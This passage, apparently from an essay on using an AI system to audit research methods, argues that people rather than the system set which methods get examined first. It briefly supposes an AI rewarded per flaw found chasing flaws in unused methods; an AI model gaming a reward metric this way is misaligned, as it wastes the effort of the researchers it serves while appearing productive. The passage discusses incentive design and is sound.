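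Even then, people should decide which methods the system examines for flaws first. A flaw in a method that laboratories rely on matters far more than ten flaws in methods nobody uses, but rewarding the system for the number of flaws it finds would encourage it to look for flaws in the unused methods.
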